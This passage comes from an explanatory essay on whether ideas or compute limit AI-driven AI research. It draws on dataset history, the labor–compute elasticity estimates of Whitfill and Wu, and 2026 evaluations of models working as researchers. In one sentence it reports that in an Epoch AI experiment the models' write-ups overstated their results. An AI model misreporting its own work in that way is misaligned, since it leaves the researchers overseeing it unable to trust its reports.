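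Their gains also required a lot of compute. If each of the five networks made 16 passes through the text, as their settings imply, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, roughly twice as much as GPT-1. The Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from 2002, would have needed about four months to do this at 30% of its peak speed. Researchers in 2005 had the text and at least some of the ideas, but hardly anyone had enough compute for the experiment.

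The final model doesn't have to be so large. Kim and colleagues used eight networks to generate new text, then trained a single network of 300 million weights on that text and the original. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. More surprisingly, a network trained on the original text and the output of one network of its own size did better than that network, even though the output added no new information about the world.

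In a test closer to current practice, the group trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight such models gave a score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens.

### What this means for automated research

AI systems that do AI research could find unused value in existing datasets, but how quickly depends on whether ideas or compute are the main constraint. If ideas are missing, a system that thinks faster than people could use up that value quickly. Ideas may have been the constraint for TIMIT in the late 1990s, at least at the best-equipped laboratories. Faster thinking helps much less when compute is the constraint. For example, a researcher who had worked out the design of GPT-1 in 2002 would still have needed the Earth Simulator supercomputer to train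 it.

The two constraints are hard to separate because researchers use compute to find ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well research labor can replace research compute. Their model combines compute $K$ and labor $L$ into research effort $F$. With equal weight on both, it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

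The *elasticity of substitution* between labor and compute, $\sigma$, is above 1 if they are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each, and AI systems then multiply its labor by 100 while compute stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however much labor is added.

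Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

But experiments on leading models required more compute as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

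The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is the quantity that matters in the second version. The staff counts also include people who don't do research.

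The history of the old datasets gives some support to both versions. Trials on TIMIT and the treebank took little compute, and researchers learned a lot from them about which designs and settings work. But small trials can mislead. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so someone who tested only small networks might have discarded the most valuable idea of the period.

Patel and Han pass on a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers might find better data more easily, because they could test many ways of selecting text by training models on each. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a need for new data would slow such systems without stopping them. These arguments are plausible, but every test of a new text collection still takes compute.

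Direct tests of AI models as researchers have given mixed results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human method lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results. Ideas seem to have been the constraint here, although a single invention is a small sample.

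*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Models do much better when a computer can check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks.

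In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something closer to the substitution Whitfill and Wu had in mind. They gave models eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding program, the same for every model, ran them. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on an H100 GPU or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, at least two on each, and the models' results were compared with the best human attempt.

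Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. At least on these tasks, better choices of experiment replaced some compute. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

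The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of a recent speed-up. Reaching a known standard with fewer experiments is evidently a different skill from going far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, as people still do at AI companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.
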